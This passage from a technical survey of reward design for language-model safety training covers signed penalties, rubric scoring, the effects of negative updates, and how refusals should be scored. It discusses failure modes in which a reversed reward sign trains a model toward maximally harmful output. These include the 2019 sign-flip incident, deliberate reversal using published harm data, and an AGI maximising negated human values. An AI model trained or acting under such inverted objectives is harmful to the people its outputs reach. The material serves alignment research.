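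A score of −10 looks like a severe penalty, but refusals start at −5, so the gap between them is only 5 points. If a safe answer would score h, and both ceilings apply, the conversion to the signed form gives

$$\lambda=\frac{-5-(-10)}{h-(-5)}=\frac{5}{h+5}$$

| Helpfulness score of a safe answer | Penalty λ | Answering pays if the risk of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
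| −3 | 2.5 | 29% |

The scores in the first column are examples, since the report gives no typical values for WorldPM. At any of them, answering can have a higher expected reward than refusing, even when the risk of harm is one that most developers would consider far too high. Much of the pressure towards safety has to come from a fourth kind of output, a safe reply that the guard doesn't classify as a refusal. For a harmful request, such a reply might give general information or suggest something else to do, and it keeps its full helpfulness score.

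The team generated eight responses to each prompt and removed prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. They trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a method related to GRPO, and then tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. They used two other models to judge safety, so that the guard model wasn't evaluating models it had helped train.

| Model | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refusals |
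|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Without reasoning: guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Without reasoning: hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| With reasoning: before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| With reasoning: guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| With reasoning: hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The Qwen team emphasises the WildGuard figures, according to which the hybrid reward made the model almost completely safe. But the stricter judge still found about one output in seven unsafe without reasoning and one in six with it. The report doesn't specify whether the refusal rate covers harmful prompts, harmless ones or both. A 5% rate would be excellent if it included harmful prompts, but much less impressive if it covered only harmless ones.

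General ability changed little in the mode without reasoning. With reasoning, the hybrid model won 16.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, up from 13.7%, but its accuracy dropped from 65.6% to 63.5% on competition mathematics and from 55.9% to 51.2% on difficult science questions. The guard-only model lost 2.8 points on the science questions and gained slightly in mathematics.

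The comparison between the two rewards provides little evidence about whether harmful output should score zero or less. The hybrid reward moved refusals from the top of the scale to near the bottom and also added a helpfulness score. Either change could explain why the refusals disappeared.

### Negative points in a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well models handle conversations about health. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available.

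If a user describes chest pain, a rubric might give 7 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. The score is the answer's total divided by 10, the maximum number of points. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the dose scores (7 − 8)/10 = −0.1. One that only recommends the dose scores −0.8, and one that meets no criterion scores zero.

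OpenAI averages the scores from all conversations before limiting the final result to the range from 0 to 1, so a score of −0.8 in one conversation can cancel a score of +0.8 in another. The lower limit changes the result only if the overall average is below zero.

If a developer used such a rubric as a training reward and clipped each conversation's score at zero, the answers at −0.8 and −0.1 would tie with an empty answer, as under a zero-floor reward. The dangerous dose would still lower the score of an answer that met both positive criteria from 1 to 0.2. Clipping each conversation therefore keeps the penalty for answers that are otherwise good but removes it for the worst ones.

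Dividing by the available points also makes the penalty smaller for longer rubrics. The same dangerous dose lowers the score by 0.8 if the rubric has 10 positive points and by 0.2 if it has 40.

### Meaningful zeros and mere orderings

HealthBench's zero has a clear meaning because it is the score of an answer that does nothing the physicians listed, good or bad. Zero also has a clear meaning in Safe RLHF's cost model, where it marks the boundary between answers that crowdworkers label harmful and those they label harmless. Because crowdworkers label each answer on its own, costs for different prompts can be compared, at least roughly. Rule-based rewards only put answers in order, with minimum gaps between their scores. Safe RLHF's helpfulness model also only orders answers, but without minimum gaps.

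Qwen's hybrid reward applies fixed constants to scores from WorldPM, whose zero point may be arbitrary. If WorldPM learned from comparisons, as preference models usually do, adding 5 points to every score would not change the preferences it predicts. But a safe answer that scored 0 would now score 5 while the ceilings stayed the same, and λ would fall from 1 to 0.5. A developer who replaces the helpfulness model therefore has to check the constants again, even if the new model ranks answers identically.

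### A reward with its sign reversed

An objection in principle to all these designs is that a bug could reverse the sign of the reward. Harmful output, which normally gets the lowest scores, would then get the highest, and training would push the model toward the most harmful output it can produce.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a case in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way, using a reward model based on human choices between continuations. They had told the labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. After the sign flipped, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage was. The researchers were asleep during the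 run and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish. The KL penalty is part of the total that the algorithm maximises, so reversing the total pays the model for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, so the two reversals presumably cancelled for this term, and training maximised

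$$-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reward model was trained on people's choices of the best of several continuations, so a score of zero had no particular meaning. The model's ranking of texts was enough for the reversed training to lead to the worst kind of text.

The table uses the same objective to show how a reversal affects the two schemes. The example prompt is the same as before, with 20% good help, 50% refusals and 30% harm at the start, and β = 0.5.

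| Intended scores | Harm if the sign is correct | Reversed: good help | Reversed: refusal | Reversed: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 13% | 3% | 60% | 36% |
| (1, 0, −1) | 2% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| (1, 0, −10) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the zero-floor reward, reversed training only steers the model away from good help. Refusal and harm tie for the best score, so they keep their starting ratio of 5 to 3, and harm can't exceed 37.5% of outputs even if β is very small. With the signed reward, harm alone has the best score, so its share approaches 100% as β shrinks.

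The tie provides the protection, since reversing (1, 0.5, 0), which has no tie, also makes harm the highest-scoring output. If penalties are graded by severity, reversal gives the most severe harm the highest score. For example, if a tasteless joke scores −1 and a nerve-agent recipe −99, the recipe scores 98 points more than the joke after reversal. With one penalty for all harm, they would score the same.

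If OpenAI's safe-completion reward, h·s, changes sign, bare refusals and severe violations tie for the best score. That tie protects only against a reversal of the whole reward. If a programmer misreads the safety model's output and uses 1 − s in place of s, a fully harmful and detailed answer scores 1 and every safe answer scores 0. Any reward that withholds points from harmful answers needs a way to detect them, and an error at that step can cause training to reward those answers instead.

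### Yudkowsky's argument for distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI, makes a more general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. An AGI is a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly.

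Suppose developers give an AI system an exact description, V, of everything people value. Flipping one sign would make the system maximise −V and create whatever people find most terrible. An extortionist could also use V to find the most effective threat against the system, which is the outcome with the lowest value of V.

One possible fix is to add a decoy term, W, under which the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string appearing on a piece of paper. A system with a reversed sign would then fill the universe with such paper, which is no worse than other ways of losing everything. Yudkowsky argues that this would fail because a correctly working system would notice that the event is a danger only because W describes it, and would leave W out of any successor it built. A decoy event that would sometimes occur anyway might avoid this problem, but its weight would have to be small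 enough that the system didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

He prefers that an early AGI have no full description of human values, and especially no description of what people consider worse than death. It would have a limited task and avoid all side effects except those its operators allow. If people label outcomes for it, they can give death and anything worse than death the same label, so that a reversed system has nothing directing it toward the worst outcomes.

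Yudkowsky thinks developers can stay far away from outcomes worse than extinction, because those outcomes are a much smaller target than ordinary catastrophes. He doesn't demand the same distance from ordinary catastrophes. In his view, any system powerful enough to be of great use is close to one that could destroy the world, much as a calculator that returns 34 is close to one that returns −34, and developers simply have to prevent the error.

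This argument does not carry over directly to a language model's reward. Yudkowsky is discussing a goal that the system itself holds and acts on, whereas a training reward is a program that runs outside the model. Flipping its sign after training ends has no effect on the model's behaviour. The harms that a chat reward penalises are also far less extreme than the ones he discusses. The parallel is closest for a system that keeps learning from rewards while in use, because a faulty software update could flip the reward's sign at any time.

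### Whether anyone would notice

The simplest reply is that developers would notice. In the table, reversing the signed reward raises harm from 30% to 81%, which any safety test would catch. The 2019 bug was obvious once someone read the output, and the developers lost one training run.

Nobody read the output until the run was over. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests a remedy from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeller who saw something wrong stop the training run. This requires people to look at the outputs, and there may be no labellers when a guard model or an automated grader provides the rewards. Large runs also continue through the night because idle computers are expensive.

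Before training, Mu and colleagues run an automated test of whether the combined reward ranks a set of held-out outputs in the right order. A reversed reward model would fail this test, but the test would miss an error in the code that runs after scoring, such as one that flips the sign of the advantage. Checking the share of harmful outputs every few training steps would catch both errors.

Partial reversals are harder to find than complete ones. A rule-based reward has about 20 weights for each type of request, and a wrong sign on one of them might only make the model's refusals more judgmental. A test that reports averages could also miss an error limited to one language or topic. But partial errors do less damage, unless the affected topic is very dangerous.

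A reversal can also be deliberate. Dai and colleagues published their data on harmful answers, and they warn that someone could use it to train a model with "reversed objectives". Noticing the reversal wouldn't prevent this, because the person training the model wants it. A published cost model would make this easier, since it already ranks harmful answers by severity.

### Knowledge of harm without a penalty

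Another reply is that a language model doesn't need a penalty for harm to learn what harm is, because it learns about poisons, insults and fraud from text before any reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues used a model trained only to be helpful as their grader, and it was more precise at recognising disallowed content. The Qwen team needed unsafe responses to train its guard model and got them from a model without safety training, because safety-trained models rarely write any.

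A reader commenting on Arbital raises the same difficulty for Yudkowsky's proposal. To learn that people value being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with being in pain, so by learning what people value it also learns what they want to avoid.

This reply only partly answers the objection. A model may be able to recognize harmful output without tending to produce it. A signed reward adds a gradient that points away from harm, but a bug can reverse that gradient and train the model to produce harmful output. The 2019 model could presumably write explicit text before the bug, but it did so for every passage only after the reversed training.

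The choice then depends on how likely an unnoticed reversal is and how much worse its results would be. In the table, the signed reward with λ = 1 lowers harm by 11 percentage points when the sign is correct and raises it by 45 points when the sign is reversed. If all harmful outputs are equally bad, the signed reward produces less harm on average unless the chance of an unnoticed reversal is above 20%. If the harmful outputs of a reversed model are a thousand times worse, the threshold drops to about one in 4,000. The 20% threshold is probably more relevant for a chat model that people test before release. If a system's worst actions would be catastrophic, developers may find it hard to guarantee that the chance of an unnoticed reversal is below even one in 4,000.

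A developer can reduce this risk and still score harm below refusal by giving all harms above a certain level of severity the same penalty. A reversed reward would still favour severe harm, but it would not favour the worst harms over others above that level. The drawback is that ordinary training would not distinguish between them either.

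## What pushing outputs down does to a model's other outputs

When a negative score makes a harmful output less likely, other outputs gain the probability it loses, and some of those outputs may also be harmful.

### One push on four outputs

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. For illustration, we can treat whole outputs the same way. Suppose the model samples output y, which scores −1, and the algorithm uses no baseline. With a step size of η, the update changes the logits by

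$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_v\ \text{ for every other output } v$$

The update lowers y's logit and raises the other logits, with the largest increases for outputs that were already common. This makes common outputs more likely relative to rarer ones, whereas lowering y's logit alone would leave the ratios between the other outputs unchanged.

Suppose a model answers the rat question with a recipe for a poisonous gas 50% of the time, a second recipe using other chemicals 30%, a refusal 15% and good help 5%. The table shows what happens when training repeatedly pushes down the first recipe with η = 1, which makes each step much larger than in real training.

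| Output | Start | After 1 update | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | 50% | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Second recipe | 30% | 43% | 75% | 93% |
| Refusal | 15% | 19% | 17% | 6% |
| Good help | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| All harm | 80% | 76% | 79% | 93% |

The first update moves about three quarters of the freed probability to the second recipe. After five updates the model almost never produces the first recipe, but it is more harmful than it was at the start. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this concentration of probability on the most likely alternative the "squeezing effect".

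The example assumes that training keeps pushing down the same output, as it might with a fixed set of harmful texts. If the model generates new outputs for every batch, the second recipe soon appears in the samples and training pushes it down too. With scores of (1, 0, −1), the average update at the starting point lowers the logits of both recipes and raises those of refusal and good help.

A batch contains only a few of the harmful outputs a model could write. *ANCORA* (2026) compares the update from a group of N samples, one of them good, with an ideal update that covers all M possible outputs. Each sampled bad output gets a weight of 1/N, whereas the ideal update would give every possible bad output a weight of 1/M. The paper argues that, over many steps, the model learns to avoid the particular bad outputs that were sampled instead of bad outputs in general.

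### Training on wrong answers alone

Despite this, negative updates can work well on their own. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. Positive sample reinforcement updated the model only on correct answers, each scored +1, while negative sample reinforcement updated it only on wrong answers, each scored −1. Because neither method subtracted a baseline, the first was equivalent to scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and the second to scoring correct answers 0 and wrong answers −1.

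The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. The first number in each cell is the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt. The second is the percentage it solves at least once in 256 attempts, which depends on how varied its answers are.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
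| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone did nearly as well as GRPO on the first attempt and kept the model's outputs as varied as before training. Training on correct answers alone made the model less varied, so with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since 6.7 points is only two of the test's 30 problems. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, while training on correct answers brought no improvement.

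Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that when the model makes a mistake, the update moves probability towards the alternatives that were already likely. For a model that solves 63% of these problems in one attempt, many of those alternatives are correct. On a prompt where most of a model's likely outputs are harmful, the same mechanism would mainly replace one harmful output with another.

Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone, but not when correct answers kept a weight of 0.1. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions more generally that the effect of one negative update may not persist once it interacts with many others. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that training needs both correct and wrong answers.

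### When the preferred answer falls too

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall even while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and ask which outputs become more likely instead.

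The simplest experiment used a single prompt with a statement that the model had to accept or reject in one token. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" replaced it.

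The cause lies in how a model computes logits. It represents its current state as a vector, h, and each token has a vector of its own, W. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on the pair moves h in the direction of

$$W_{\text{preferred}}-W_{\text{rejected}}$$

and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point the same way. Imagine that the vectors had only one dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +0.5, which points towards agreement. A step in that direction lowers both "No" and "Never", widens the gap between them as intended, and raises "Yes".

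The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe prompts and trained them only to refuse more of them. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a refusal counted as better than a response that complied. If both refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of a similar one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

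To find the pairs responsible, the researchers added up the model's state vectors over all the tokens of each response, giving H₊ for the preferred response and H₋ for the rejected one, and computed

$$\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

The score is high when the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. Across subsets of a general preference dataset, higher scores always accompanied larger drops in the preferred answers' probability, whereas the number of edits between the two texts did not predict the drop. The experiments on refusal data used a length-adjusted version of the score. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less.

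This failure came from ranking one acceptable output below another. If every refusal scored zero, two refusals would tie and training would not push either one down. Two harmful responses would also tie, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of harmful responses reduced refusals too.

A milder form occurs in group-relative training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that pushing down wrong answers often limited how much more likely correct answers became, or even made them less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) shows that this effect is worse when wrong answers have a low probability under the current model or closely resemble correct ones.

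Negative examples that resemble good outputs can also be more useful for training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible wrong answers were much more effective, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The examples that teach a model most about the boundary between good and bad outputs therefore also carry the greatest risk of pushing down good ones. In safety training, an example would be a safe explanation of a chemical hazard paired with a similar explanation that includes a dangerous detail.

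### Penalties that never run out

When a model generates its own training outputs, the penalty on an output weakens as that output becomes less likely. The average push against an output with probability π is proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.0099 at a probability of 1%. But if the harmful text comes from a stored dataset, it appears in training however unlikely the model has made it, and the push is 1 − π, or 0.99 at the same probability. The loss is then log π, which has no lower limit, so training can always lower it by making the text less likely.

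Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the consequences for unlearning, which aims to remove particular information from a trained model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted answers, made the model forget at first, but its performance on everything else soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

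Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred answer. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

which can't fall below zero. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

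The weight is 1 at the start of training. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, and it falls to about 0.02 when the answer has become 10²⁰ times less likely, which can happen quickly for a long text. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

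When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining 90% passed the benchmark's test of forgetting while largely preserving performance. The ordinary training also improved the forgetting, up to a point. The researchers think it helps the model keep its sentence patterns while losing the facts. When asked about a forgotten author, the model answered fluently but got the details wrong, so the probability taken from the correct answers had gone to false answers of the same form. This is acceptable for invented authors, but if a developer used NPO on a dangerous medical dose, the model might state a different wrong dose.

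Limiting the size of the penalty doesn't bound the loss. Scores of −1 and −10 on a stored text both multiply log π, which has no lower limit, so the smaller score only makes the loss fall more slowly. This helps explain why plain REINFORCE collapsed on stored answers scored ±1 in Le Roux and colleagues' experiments. DPO coped better with wrong answers there, but still did worse than their own method, which gradually weakens the push.

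### Weighting good and bad outputs unequally

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give positive and negative updates different weights, with some favoring the positive and others the negative. Zhu and colleagues reduce the weight of correct answers to a tenth. AsymRE, a method for training on older outputs, instead lowers the baseline, which makes correct answers contribute more strongly to the update (*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, 2026).

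The age of the outputs probably explains part of the disagreement, since training can keep pushing down an older model's wrong answer after the current model has stopped producing it. Le Roux and colleagues' results suggest that the main danger is a push that doesn't weaken as the answer becomes less likely. With their tapered method, training on old outputs worked best when correct answers had an effective share of 10–20%. If 63% of answers are correct, Zhu and colleagues' weight of 0.1 gives correct answers a share of about 15%, which falls within that range.

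Other methods adjust the weights on positive and negative samples during training. *EntroPIC* (2025) monitors entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, and adjusts these weights to keep it near a target. The paper proves that, when rewards take only two values and the average advantage is zero, training only on positive samples lowers entropy and training only on negative samples raises it.

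*BAPO* (2025) seems to contradict this. When its training included more low-probability tokens with negative advantages in the update, entropy fell faster and performance got worse. The four-output example shows how both can be true. Pushing down the most common output evens out the probabilities at first, but pushing down an output that is already rare mostly raises the probability of the most common one. A large penalty is therefore most useful against harmful outputs that the model produces often.

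### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built unequal weights and a reference point into the loss itself. The method needs no pairs, only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each output. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO minimises the average of λ_y − v, where λ_y is the weight for the output's label and

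$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)&\text{if the output is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)&\text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The value r is zero when an output is as likely as it was before training. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own outputs, so it measures how far the model has drifted from where it started. An undesirable output counts as a loss when its log-probability has risen by more than z₀. KTO's neutral point therefore depends on this drift, not on a refusal or any other output that a designer considers neutral.

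Computing the reference point z₀ exactly would require slow sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and they set negative estimates to zero. Leaving out the reference point lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on school mathematics and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing the S-shaped function σ with a straight line, which removes the bound on gains and losses, lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard much more, from 52.6% to 6.1%.

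Because of this bound, the gradient is largest at r = z₀ and shrinks in both directions. With β = 0.1, an output whose log-probability is 50 away from the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum gradient. This protects against wrong labels and endless pushing, but training also barely affects an undesirable output that has already become far more likely than it was at the start.

The weights λ_D and λ_U play much the same role as the penalty λ. Suppose a certain answer gets the label "undesirable" a fraction p of the time. The slope of σ is the same on both sides of the reference point, so the two pushes balance when

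$$p=\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}$$

This is the break-even rule with λ = λ_U/λ_D. For n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5. With equal numbers of each, training reinforces an answer unless at least 50–60% of its labels are negative, which is far too lenient for serious harm.

The KTO researchers found this range by experiment, mostly on capability benchmarks. With λ_U fixed at 1, lowering λ_D from 1 to 0.5 reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6% to 30.5%, and raising λ_D to 2 reduced accuracy to 45.3%. The researchers suggest giving undesirable examples the greater total weight for tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters more, such as preventing toxic language, but they report no test of this in these experiments. KTO also has only two labels, so a designer who wants (1, 0, −λ) has to label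 refusals desirable or undesirable, or leave them out of the data.

### Text that a model has only learned to avoid

A model may have to memorise a particular text to make it very unlikely. Fabien Roger's *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023) examines whether such a text can later appear in the model's outputs. Roger illustrates the danger with an AI system that finds and exploits a bug in a company's code. If developers train the system on this episode with the lowest possible reward, it may remember the bug because it has learned not to use it.

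The experiment used Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possibilities. Roger first trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then used DPO to make 2,560 specific passwords unlikely after the same word, showing each one 60 times. In the last phase, he trained the model to write 95% of these passwords after the word "reverse", while the earlier training continued. He never trained it to write the other 5%.

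After "reverse", the model nevertheless gave these held-out passwords a probability 13% above chance on average, at the point in training when the effect peaked. The result was consistent across eight runs and very unlikely to be luck, but the effect was far too small to reveal a password. The chance of guessing one at random is about one in 4 × 10²², and even if the 13% increase applied to every token, the model would be only seven times as likely as a random guess to produce the complete password.

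The effect appeared in only some Pythia models, and only when less than a quarter of the avoided passwords were held out. Roger also had to freeze half of the network during the DPO phase to stop the model from storing the passwords in its last layers, where other prompts could not have retrieved them. He describes the set-up as a worst case. He chose DPO because reinforcement learning would have taken much longer to make the model memorise the passwords. He expects that long reinforcement learning runs would give similar results, but he did not show this.

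The risk is probably small for ordinary safety training. A harmful answer that the model wrote itself contains little information new to the model, and most successful attempts to get around safety training recover abilities from before that training, as Roger notes. The concern is greater for harmful texts from outside, such as weapon instructions corrected by an expert that a developer adds as an example of what to avoid. For that information to leak, later training must also reward the model for reproducing similar forbidden text, which could happen if a developer trained it to write attacks for safety tests.

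Someone who can see the model's token probabilities could extract such a text more directly, by looking for tokens that are abnormally unlikely and reconstructing what the model has learned to avoid. Roger recommends that developers either limit the sensitive information in their training data, even in examples that always get the lowest reward, or show that this kind of leak is very unlikely.

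## What a refusal should score

Most of the rewards described so far score a refusal at zero, as if refusing left everyone as well off as before. A designer who decides that refusing a reasonable request leaves people worse off can score it below zero, which favors answering. With scores of 1 for a helpful answer, 0 for a refusal and −9 for a harmful answer, answering has the higher expected score when the risk of harm is below 10%. Lowering the refusal score to −1 raises that threshold to 20% without changing the score for harm.

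### The case for and against a neutral refusal

The usual argument for scoring harmful outputs well below refusals is that people can recover from a refusal. They can rephrase the question, use a search engine or ask a pharmacist, and they usually lose only some time. Nobody can undo a poisoning caused by a bad answer about rats. The person poisoned may also be a neighbour who never used the model or chose to trust it.

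But asking elsewhere takes time, and a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets may not have any. The availability of other sources is also an argument for answering dangerous requests. If a user can easily find the answer elsewhere, refusing does little harm, but answering may add little harm too. Small losses also add up, since a model that wrongly refuses 1% of a million harmless requests does so 10,000 times.

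These arguments justify a large penalty for severe harm to other people. They give much weaker support for refusing when the risk is mild and falls on the user who asked.

### Harm compared with what?

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action, and count harm only where the default would have been better:

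$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}})\big]$$

Here U is how well off the person is. The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80 of 100 patients survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but of every 100 patients, treatment 2 kills 10 who would have recovered without it.

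To make an agent avoid such harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the utility:

$$V=U-a\,h$$

The number a is the agent's "harm aversion". At a = 0, the agent cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent between the two treatments.

Because withholding treatment is the default, the formula assigns no harm when a doctor withholds treatment 1 from 100 patients, even though the treatment would have saved 30 of them. If treatment 1 were the default, those 30 deaths would count as harm. Richens and colleagues allow either default. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice.

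For a language model, the default can determine the size of the penalty. Suppose a helpful answer is worth 1 to the user, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −1, and the designer sets *a* to 8.

| Default | Good help | Refusal | Harm | Equivalent λ | Answering pays if the risk of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 10% |
| Good help | 1 | −8 | −17 | 1 | 50% |

Harm aversion makes a harmful answer count nine times as much when refusal is the default. If the default is good help, a refusal also counts as harm and gets the extra weight too, so the equivalent λ is 1 for any value of a. A designer who takes good help as the default can justify a large λ only by arguing that a harmful answer does much more damage than a good one does good.

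Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An event causes harm if it causes the outcome's utility to fall below that level. On their account, inaction can also cause harm, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. Beckers et al. don't specify the default and consider it an advantage that people can disagree about it.

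One of their examples is an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do but overlooks an operable tumour. The patient dies, and the family compares this with what would have happened under a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. The two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed. A dispute over a refused medical question could take the same form, with the user comparing the refusal with a doctor's advice and the developer comparing it with having no assistant at all. The example of the plants suggests that the developer's promises matter. Refusing a question about doses is harder to defend in a product sold for medical advice than in a general chatbot.

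Beckers and colleagues give another example, which bears on the argument that dangerous information is available elsewhere. A military drone bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing outcomes would suggest no harm, yet most people would say the drone harmed them. By the same reasoning, a model that supplies a poison recipe can cause harm even if the user would have found another recipe. The availability of other sources may therefore excuse a refusal more easily than it excuses a harmful answer.

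*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a newer definition of harm that has no fixed default. It compares two actions and takes the one that works better on average. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse under that action than they would have under the other. If answering is better on average, the harm rate is the share of users for whom a refusal would have been better. If refusing is better on average, it is the share who would have done better with an answer, so refusing can harm some users even when it is the right policy.

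The best default score for a refusal probably depends on the request. Someone who asks for a nerve agent has no claim to an answer, and a refusal is better for the potential victims. But a person asking how two common medicines interact can reasonably expect the answer a pharmacist would give.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

The early Anthropic assistants that recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure had learned a safe reply and used it too widely. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show one way this happens. They fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals, then had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request while keeping the rest of its content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting them out legally.

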